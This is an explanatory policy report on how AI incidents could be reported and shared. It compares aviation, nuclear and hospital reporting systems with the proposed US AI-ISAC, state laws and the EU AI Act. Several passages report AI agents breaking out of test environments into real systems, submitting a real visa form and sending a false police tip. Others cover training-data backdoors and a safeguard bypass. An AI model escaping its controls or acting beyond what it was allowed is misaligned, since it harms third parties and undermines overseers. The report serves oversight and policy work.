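Courts disagree about whether the federal privilege covers documents that serve two purposes. Many states require hospitals to keep records of serious errors, and Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see them. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the state's supreme court ruled that the privilege did not cover reports that Florida law required the hospital to keep. In 2024, a federal appeals court took a broader view in a case involving BayCare Medical Group, ruling that a document could be privileged even if the provider had not kept it solely for a patient safety organization. AI developers could face the same uncertainty if a law required them to keep incident records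 that they also wanted to share in confidence.

Hospitals don't have to work with a patient safety organization (PSO). In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, did so. Of those hospitals, 80% said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent future events.

Learning at the national level was much slower. The 2005 law called for a network of databases to combine de-identified information from PSOs across the country, but the network did not publish its first data until 2019. PSOs did not have to contribute, and those that did had to convert their reports to a common format. During those 14 years, hospitals could get useful advice from their own PSO, but if several PSOs each received one report of the same rare error, the pattern could have gone unnoticed.

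### Whether reporting prevented accidents

Flying and nuclear power have both become much safer since the 1970s, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from sharing reports. NASA says how many accidents ASRS has prevented is "unknowable". It credits the system with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from nonessential activities during critical parts of a flight, and says the automatic collision-warning system in airliners began with ASRS. Reports could plausibly have saved lives in these ways, but aircraft, navigation and training improved over the same decades, and there is no otherwise similar country without a reporting system to compare against.

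The number of reports also doesn't reliably show whether flying has become safer. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. According to AIN, when reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's program declined in 2025, the foundation suggested that flying might have become safer but warned that employees might have stopped taking part.

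INPO has better numbers but no comparison group, because every US nuclear operator is a member. It says the typical plant now produces more than 93% of the power it could, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near record lows. According to Camacho, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled INPO's effects in 1998 and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. The researchers had to assume how plants would have performed without INPO, because nobody could observe that.

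INPO also cites problems that eased after it stepped in. Generator faults used to cause about two emergency shutdowns a year across the industry, but by 2003 the figure had risen to around five. INPO began special inspections in 2004 and suspended them once performance improved. The inspections may well have helped, but an unusually bad period is often followed by a more normal one even without intervention, so a simple before-and-after comparison tends to overstate the effect of the intervention. Unusually good periods are also often followed by more normal ones. Emergency shutdowns of all kinds rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, which does not prove that INPO had become less effective.

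The hospital figures are weaker still, because they record what hospitals believed about their PSOs, not how many patients were harmed. The best evidence for all three systems is therefore individual cases in which someone reported a hazard and someone else removed it, and the evidence that ISACs reduce losses is no stronger.

### What an ISAC lacks

The three systems have several features that a typical ISAC does not:

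| | ASRS | INPO | PSOs | Typical ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Plants | Hospitals and other providers | Member companies |
| What the analysts look for | Human error and confusing procedures | Weak equipment, training and management | Causes of medical errors | Attackers' methods and traces |
| Who checks the fix | Nobody at ASRS | INPO | Usually the hospital | Usually the member |
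| What the public can read | Individual cases without names | Very little | National statistics | Some advisories and guides |

Reports from individuals matter because a company may not know about a near-miss, or may prefer not to mention it. An engineer who sees a firewall stop an AI agent from reaching a real website has learned something useful, but no customer has complained and the security team may see nothing to investigate. An ISAC would learn of it only if the company decided to report it.

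After a break-in, an ISAC's members mainly want to know how to recognize and block the intruder, whereas an ASRS analyst wants to know why a competent pilot misunderstood an instruction, which may require talking to the pilot. Investigators of an AI agent would similarly have to ask why its instructions were unclear or why nobody had tested the network. An ISAC could hire people for this work, though Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Priorities* that few experts know both machine learning and cybersecurity.

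Checking that a reported problem has been fixed is the hardest feature to copy. INPO can do this because its members have agreed to let inspectors in, but ASRS cannot. The Washington collision showed how long a known hazard can last when nobody has to respond to reports of it.

An ISAC could publish de-identified cases more easily, since some centers already remove names from alerts or release finished reports to outsiders. But the centers lack a resource like the ASRS database, where researchers can search decades of individual failures.

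### Hiding one developer among eight

In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), Avin, Belfield and colleagues suggested letting AI developers report their incidents anonymously to a trusted third party. NASA plays this role for pilots, but pilots are easier to keep anonymous because there are far more of them than leading AI developers.

Suppose a report could have come from any of eight developers. It says that an outside company built the test environment, which is true of four of them. It also says that the agent was filling out web forms, a task that only two of those four use in their tests. Finally, it says that the public can download the model, which is true of only one of those two. A well-informed reader can now identify the developer, although none of the three facts would have been enough alone.

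If any of *N* authors is equally likely to have written a report, and each independent fact in it is true of half of those remaining, *N*/2^*k* candidates are left after *k* facts. Identifying the author therefore takes log₂ *N* facts. With eight developers it takes three, which a report can easily contain in its first paragraph. It takes about 12 for the 5,000 members of FS-ISAC and about 17 for 100,000 pilots.

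Real facts don't narrow down the possible authors so neatly. Some facts overlap, so the second adds little to the first. Others, such as the name of a model or an internal tool, identify the author immediately. Readers also have prior suspicions, and might attribute an anonymous report to a developer that has recently disclosed similar incidents, even if a more secretive competitor wrote it. Candid companies could then be blamed for other companies' failures.

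The details that identify a developer are often the ones that others need, such as the model version, the instructions and the action log. Removing them limits what others can learn about models more than what they can learn about test environments. For example, a de-identified report on the visa case might say only that an agent submitted a real form because the practice form had failed to load. This would still help another developer look for broken test pages, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether a certain model tends to ignore its instructions.

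Gekker and colleagues suggest combining information from several companies, as ASIAS does, and limiting who may see it. A center could wait until three developers had reported similar failures and then publish a single account. If it published after only two had reported, each could subtract its own incident and would know that the rest came from one other company. But waiting for a third report delays the warning, and a rare failure might never occur three times. The United crew's near-miss in 1974 was a single event, so such a rule would have kept it from TWA.

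Individual employees are even harder to hide. If six people worked on a test, their employer may be able to guess who filed the report, however carefully the center edits it. Protection from dismissal would help them more than a promise of anonymity.

### Where the comparison fails

The United and TWA crews made the same error on the same approach, so a warning from one could have applied unchanged to the other. Nuclear plants also have a lot in common, since US commercial reactors are of two main types, and INPO has run separate inspection programs for the materials in each. AI agents, however, differ in their models, training, software and permissions. Even two Anthropic models reacted differently when researchers gave them clues that their targets were real. A developer that receives a report therefore has to test whether the lesson applies to its own model, whereas an airline could often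 just tell its pilots.

Pilots and nuclear operators need licenses, which gives regulators something to offer those who report incidents. The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's license because it has the power to suspend one. AI engineers do not need a license, and neither do most companies that deploy an agent. They are more likely to fear a lawsuit, a lost customer or an angry employer, none of which an agency can waive. Pilots also have a personal stake in safety because they are on board the aircraft, while an engineer whose agent escapes from a test is rarely in any danger.

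The older industries also change much more slowly than AI. INPO began sending teams to inspect steam generators in 1996, and a successor program was still running more than 20 years later. Gekker and colleagues warn that a weakness found in an AI system may be irrelevant within months because developers keep replacing their models. The three to six months that PSA Airlines waited for its ASIAS data could be most of the useful life of such a finding, and a delay as long as the hospital network's would outlast many generations of models.

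AI developers can test a proposed fix more easily than airlines can. A developer can give the same model the same task hundreds of times, with and without the fix, and count the failures, whereas nobody could fly TWA 514 again to find out whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the crash.

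## The proposed AI-ISAC and the other reporting channels for AI incidents

The US government announced an information sharing and analysis center for AI (AI-ISAC) in July 2025. Since then it has opened or begun to design several other channels for reports about AI systems, and US states and the European Union have imposed legal duties to report. Developers can now report incidents through many channels, but most accept only some kinds of incident.

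### A center that does not exist

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 assigned the AI-ISAC to DHS as lead, together with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's NIST. Under the plan, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the center would help U.S. critical infrastructure sectors exchange "AI-security threat information and intelligence".

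That wording describes an ordinary ISAC in most respects. It covers threats and is aimed at sectors such as banking, energy and healthcare. It does not mention failures without an attacker or specify the role of AI developers. Cybersecurity Dive expected that developers would share information through the center and brief the government, which could then warn other businesses about AI-written phishing emails, malware that acts by itself or weaknesses in AI models.

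The AI-ISAC would also be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry. A good reason to try this is that a bank's chatbot and a hospital's agent may run on the same model. A flaw in that model could show up at both, but FS-ISAC and Health-ISAC would each see only the evidence from their own members.

The last substantial news of the center came on February 3, 2026, when Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, spoke at an industry conference. He said that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was moving through the government and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were still weighing how much of a role industry should have in leading the center. They also worried about duplicating something companies already had, and about designing the center so badly that companies would later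 create "a separate, parallel group".

As of early December 2026, the AI-ISAC does not exist. More than 16 months after the Action Plan, no agency has announced an opening date, a list of members or a decision on the memo. The Frontier Model Forum's members already had their own agreement, and in August 2026 a second industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans for a parallel channel, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it as a way to share threat intelligence about agents.

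### CISA's absence from the task force

The center's prospects have probably worsened since February, because the White House has moved its AI security work away from CISA, the agency that knows ISACs best. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October. Geller reported on October 5 that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026), and four weeks later that it was still missing (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators.

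CISA, a DHS agency, runs the government's automated exchange of threat indicators, and one of its officials described the AI-ISAC in February. A task force without CISA could still create a center, but it would have to rebuild or borrow some of CISA's relationships. CISA still has some involvement, since it co-wrote the October guidance on control incidents.

DHS could also give the work to ANCHOR-CI, the forum where companies and officials discuss infrastructure security. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CISA set up the forum in July 2026. In February, Andersen had said the planned forum would allow working groups on single topics, such as undersea cables. A working group on AI would be quicker to start than a new center, but it would have no analysts of its own, and the forum lacks the liability protections that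 its predecessor gave to companies.

### Disagreement over whom a center should serve

The IT-ISAC responded to the Action Plan by arguing that the country doesn't need a new center. It considers AI one of many tools that attackers use, and points out that phishing and malware don't have their own ISACs. It says an existing center can weigh AI threats against everything else its members face, and the government can already share any intelligence it has about those threats through procedures that both sides trust. The IT-ISAC says it frequently shares AI-related intelligence and has dedicated forums for doing so.

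This argument is persuasive for attacks that use AI. A bank that receives a fraudulent email needs to block it whether a person or a model wrote it. The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new center might compete with it for members and government attention, but the MS-ISAC's loss of funding and members suggests that new centers are expensive to keep running. The argument is of little use when the model is the source of the problem, because a model, unlike phishing, has a developer who can retrain it, change its permissions or search old records for more cases.

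Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want almost the opposite of what the IT-ISAC wants. They recommend that DHS create an AI-ISAC in which frontier developers and national security agencies share threat intelligence with each other. Their version would be for the companies that build the most advanced models, while the Action Plan's wording suggests one for the industries that use AI.

Their reason is that an enemy might secretly tamper with a model during training. The attacker could make the model write insecure code when it sees a trigger phrase, or perhaps one day give it a "secret loyalty", so that it works for the attacker without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of various sizes. A developer could easily miss so few documents among billions. An intelligence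 agency might know that a foreign government is planning such an attack but cannot inspect the training data, so the agency and the developer each have information the other lacks.

A center of this kind could learn about some failures that involve no human attacker, because Banerjee and Aarne count misaligned AI agents among the possible threats to a model, along with foreign states, insiders and terrorists. Their concern would cover an agent that altered another model's training data on its own, but probably not one that filled out a visa form, because that would not change any AI system.

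Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an "AI threat fusion center", which would combine what the government knows about dangerous actors with what developers know about their models. Her example is a June 2026 dispute in which the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a safeguard bypass that Anthropic considered narrow. Access returned after 18 days. Hersman blames the confusion partly on the lack of standard procedures and shared facts, which left both sides to improvise.

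Hersman is less worried about cyberattacks, where sharing arrangements exist, than about biological weapons, where government and industry have no established channel. Useful information about biological weapons is often highly classified, and cases of misuse are rare, so a company cannot learn much from its own experience. This is a strong argument for a channel that an ordinary ISAC does not provide. But her article is about misuse by hostile people. Six days after she published it, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and intelligence about hostile people would not have helped OpenAI foresee that.

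### How experts ranked incident sharing

In *AI Security Priorities*, the agenda by Gekker and colleagues, "information and incident sharing" came second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The entry calls for trusted systems through which AI developers, the rest of industry and government can share threat intelligence, incident reports and "security lessons", which could come from failures as well as attacks.

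The ranking came from structured interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. They proposed areas of work and scored them separately on importance and cost-effectiveness. Subject experts then wrote a chapter on each of the leading areas.

The scores reflect the views of about 20 insiders, so the difference between second and fifth place may mean little. The ranking also depended on the question, which was about AI security, and most of the areas that ranked highest concern thieves, spies and saboteurs. A panel of doctors or consumer lawyers might have put failures without a human attacker much higher. Still, this panel ranked one such area fifth in cost-effectiveness, the study of cases in which an advanced AI system attacks the infrastructure it runs on.

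Three of the agenda's authors, including its lead author, work for Irregular, the company that built the test environments from which Claude models broke into real systems. The authors disclose that Irregular sells security testing and could profit from several of the recommendations. RAND, a research organization that employs some of the other authors, gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias. The disclosure does not single out the recommendation on incident sharing, and a company that has been through such an incident knows firsthand what other developers would want to know.

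### Sharing channels for AI security

On January 14, 2025, six months before the Action Plan, CISA (2025) released its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership of government agencies, companies and foreign allies. The playbook sets out a voluntary process for partners to share information about AI-related cybersecurity. Its intended users include the providers and developers of AI systems and the organizations that adopt them, according to a CISA press release, so both a hospital that uses an AI model and the company that built it could report a problem.

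The playbook already does part of what the AI-ISAC is supposed to do, without a new organization. Like similar channels, it focuses on cybersecurity, so it easily covers an agent that leaks patient records after reading a hidden command but doesn't easily cover bad medical advice.

In July 2026 the US government added a coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services. President Trump had ordered it in June, out of concern that criminals or foreign states could use AI to find weaknesses in the software of banks, hospitals and energy networks. Members tell each other which weaknesses they have found to avoid duplicating work, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group includes developers of open-source models, though the White House did not name them. The weaknesses they share are ones that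 AI systems find in other organizations' software.

CISA's own incident form shows how much incident reporting is still designed around attackers. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the agency expanded the form in November 2026 to collect details from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attackers' techniques. This will make reports of attacks easier to compare. For the visa case, Anthropic would have had to leave those fields empty or describe a confused agent as if it were an intruder.

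The mandate in Mascellino's title is a planned federal rule on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure. In February, Andersen hoped to make an announcement about it within weeks, but in November the rule was still waiting for White House review.

### The task force's demand for immediate disclosure

The Super Intelligence Force took up incident reporting after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. According to Hoefer, it told developers to report incidents with their models immediately and repair any damage promptly. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, it asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

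Recent cases show why officials wanted an AI-ISAC. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

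Michael's process is unfinished. On November 12 Michael discussed progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, describes these as possible approaches, not adopted rules. The phrase "safety incidents" suggests that the standards could cover more than attacks. One of the task force's three subcommittees deals with incident reporting and response.

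According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force has 120 days for its work and has commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks. The report's subjects include model control and accountability. If the 120 days began at the October meeting, they will end in mid-February 2027.

The task force has meanwhile obtained promises about companies' internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for technical controls a month later. The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the dated commitments requires a company to report incidents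 outside the company. They could still lead to more reports, because a company has to notice an incident before it can disclose it.

### Three reporting practices in the October guidance

The day after that first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance on control incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The last three of its ten practices concern reporting: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly".

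The separation is sensible because each audience needs different information. The Philadelphia police needed to know that a particular tip was false. A federal agency would want to know whether other models might do the same. The public has an interest in whether the company took reasonable precautions. One document would be unlikely to serve all three well, and a company that has told one audience still needs to tell the others.

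According to Hoefer, the guidance also gives developers a way to report near-misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. No other federal channel for AI does this as clearly. Another recommended practice is for developers to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. This could matter a great deal when a victim is the first to notice strange activity, since a hacked company may not know whom to contact at an AI developer.

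None of the ten practices covers reporting to other developers. They might learn of an incident from the public account or from a government agency that passes the lesson on, but the agency might not share an action log that is too sensitive to publish. The guidance also lets each operator set its own criteria for how severe an incident is, and the agencies list severity scores as future work. Until a common scale exists, one company may report an event that another would not.

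NIST is working on some of these gaps. Its report IR 8621 describes a workshop on May 14, 2026, which drew more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. The Action Plan prompted both this work and the AI-ISAC, but NIST's work has moved much faster. According to NIST, the next steps include updating its general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and possibly creating new resources for model developers. NIST also wants to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. In the police case, Anthropic was both developing the model and running the agent. If a customer's agent had sent the tip, the customer would have had the instructions and Anthropic would have had the knowledge of the model, so each might have waited for the other to report.

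### What the law requires

No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its model has broken out of a test, according to Fischer and Presta. The duties that exist come mainly from states and the European Union:

- California requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and within 24 hours of discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
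- New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours from the beginning of 2027. Their definition of an incident is essentially the same as California's.
- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

The reporting thresholds are high. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition, and GovAI reports that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet it. In the EU, a serious incident involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches can also count, but its guidance is not binding.

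OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, although it remains unclear whether the company had to. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Other companies may respond by filing fuller reports, but they could equally decide not to report when the law is ambiguous.

GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends seven changes to these laws. It would extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where most of the known cases occurred. Serious cases would get an independent investigation, and the law would specify which data developers must keep for investigators. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source. To encourage companies to be candid, it would test a safe harbor that limits the penalty for those that report early.

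The last recommendation is that developers plan how to fix a failure, that someone check whether they fixed it, and that the rest of the industry learn from it. Current EU rules do not require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons. This part of the proposal resembles the nuclear industry's inspections more than anything ISACs do.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a duty to report every near-miss would make the important ones harder to find. That objection applies here unless the law defines near-misses narrowly. GovAI's safe harbor would make the problem worse in one respect, because it rewards companies for reporting when in doubt. A regulator could ask for full reports on a few specified kinds of near-miss and only a monthly count of the rest.

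### The channels compared

In the table, "undecided" means that the people designing the channel have not announced a rule.

| Channel | Attacks | Non-adversarial incidents | Near-misses | Who receives reports | What returns to other developers | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC, as proposed | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Undecided | Threat warnings, if developers can join | Undecided |
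| Existing ISACs | Yes | Seldom | Mostly failed attacks | The center and its members | Warnings, for members | Some advisories and guides |
| CISA's 2025 playbook | Yes | Only with a link to cybersecurity | No clear role | CISA and its partners | What the partners share | No fixed rule |
| July 2026 coordination group | Software weaknesses that attackers could use | No | No | Developers, essential services and government | Details of weaknesses | No fixed rule |
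| Task force process | Yes | Apparently yes | Undecided | Federal officials | Undecided | Undecided |
| October 2026 guidance | Only if an uninstructed agent is the attacker | Control incidents | Yes | Affected parties, three agencies and the public | No separate practice | An account by the developer |
| State laws | If severe | If severe | Only some imminent dangers | State officials | No guaranteed lesson | What officials or the company release |
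| EU AI Act | If severe | If severe | No | The AI Office | No guaranteed lesson | What officials or the company release |
| GovAI's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulators and investigators | Lessons and fixes | No fixed rule |

Channels that cover attacks tend to share information with other companies, because they exist to warn them. Channels that accept other kinds of failure mostly send information to a government. Only GovAI's proposal would both accept a wide range of failures and ensure that lessons reached other developers, but no legislature has adopted it.

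The false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police in July is a useful test, since it involved no attacker, no broken security and, as it turned out, hardly any harm:

| Channel | What would have happened to a report of the tip |
|---|---|
| AI-ISAC, as proposed | Outside the plan's wording, because nobody threatened a computer system |
| Existing ISACs | Members might have discussed it, but they would have had nothing to block |
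| CISA's 2025 playbook | Anthropic could have volunteered it, though it has little to do with cybersecurity |
| July 2026 coordination group | Nothing, because the tip revealed no weakness in anyone's software |
| Task force process | Anthropic would have told federal officials at once, with no known next step |
| October 2026 guidance | If it was a control incident, Anthropic would have told the police, the agencies and the public |
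| State laws | No duty to report, because the tip killed or injured nobody |
| EU AI Act | Probably no duty, though a wrongful arrest might have changed that |
| GovAI's proposal | Probably a reportable near-miss, depending on how the law defined one |

The October guidance, which is voluntary, would have been the best fit for a report of the tip. Anthropic did much of what the guidance recommends before the agencies published it, by telling the police and then the public. The task force, whose channel has the most political backing, would also have taken the report, but nobody has said whether Google or OpenAI would then have heard of it.

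The legal deadlines would not have helped the police much. Anthropic told them about the tip nine days after discovering it. If the tip had been serious enough to fall under the state laws, and all the deadlines ran from discovery, nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline and missed New York's 72-hour deadline by six days. But Anthropic had taken more than two months to discover the tip, and a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't shorten that delay. A law could shorten it by requiring developers to review their agents' records at set intervals. These laws also require developers to report to state officials, so telling the police would need a separate requirement.

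### One center or two

If the government builds the AI-ISAC, it could make the center responsible for both attacks and failures, or leave failures to a second organization modeled on the reporting systems in aviation.

The Hugging Face case supports having a single center for both attacks and failures. Hugging Face saw an intrusion by an autonomous agent that reached internal data and login credentials, while OpenAI saw a test in which models had bypassed their controls. With two separate channels, Hugging Face would naturally have reported to the one for attacks and OpenAI to the one for failures, and neither channel would have had the full account. In the first hours of such an incident, the victim cannot know whether the cause is a criminal, a foreign state or a runaway test. A combined center could compare the two reports and direct the victim to OpenAI.

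With a single center, companies also wouldn't have to decide which of two forms to fill out, and the same scarce experts could do both kinds of work.

The case for separating attack warnings from failure reports is that they serve different purposes. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues that policymakers should tie the reporting of cyber incidents to specific public purposes. A warning about an attack is meant to prevent the next one, so it has to be fast, and secrecy may keep the attacker from noticing. A report on a failure is meant to explain why it happened, which takes weeks, and the explanation is more useful when more people can read it. Rules that suit one purpose can undermine the other. For example, if a combined center marked everything AMBER by default, its lessons from failures would rarely reach academic researchers.

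Reports of attacks would also tend to take analysts' time away from reports of failures. For example, a center's analysts might be able to study 40 reports a week and always start with attacks. In a normal week, with 30 reports of attacks and 20 of failures, they would study only half of the failures, and in a bad week, with 60 reports of attacks, they would study none. If a separate team handled ten of the 40 reports and worked only on failures, it could study ten failures every week, but the center would study ten fewer attacks in the bad week. Managers would find that reduction hard to accept during a crisis unless the center's rules already required it.

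Trust is the other difficulty. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA because NASA cannot punish them. The task force's chair runs the intelligence community, and the official designing its reporting process works at the Pentagon. A company may willingly tell them about a foreign attacker but hesitate to report its own negligence. Of the agencies involved so far, NIST is the most like NASA in this respect, because it writes voluntary standards and does not issue fines.

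A single place to report incidents, with two teams behind it, would probably work better. The first form would ask what the system did and who may be affected, but not whether an attacker was involved. Both teams would see the report until that was clear. The security team would then send out warnings under the usual Traffic Light Protocol labels. The other team would interview the developer, remove names where possible and publish what it learned. Each team would need its own staff, budget and confidentiality rules, because a promise not to punish a developer means little if the people making it work alongside the regulator's staff.

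Even this design assumes that some company is monitoring the model and can report on it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that also covers open models and agents. It cites an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. When a downloaded model causes harm, its developer may have no records, and the person running it may be unknown or unwilling to talk. Only the victims could report such an incident, so a center that accepted reports only from its members would never hear of it.
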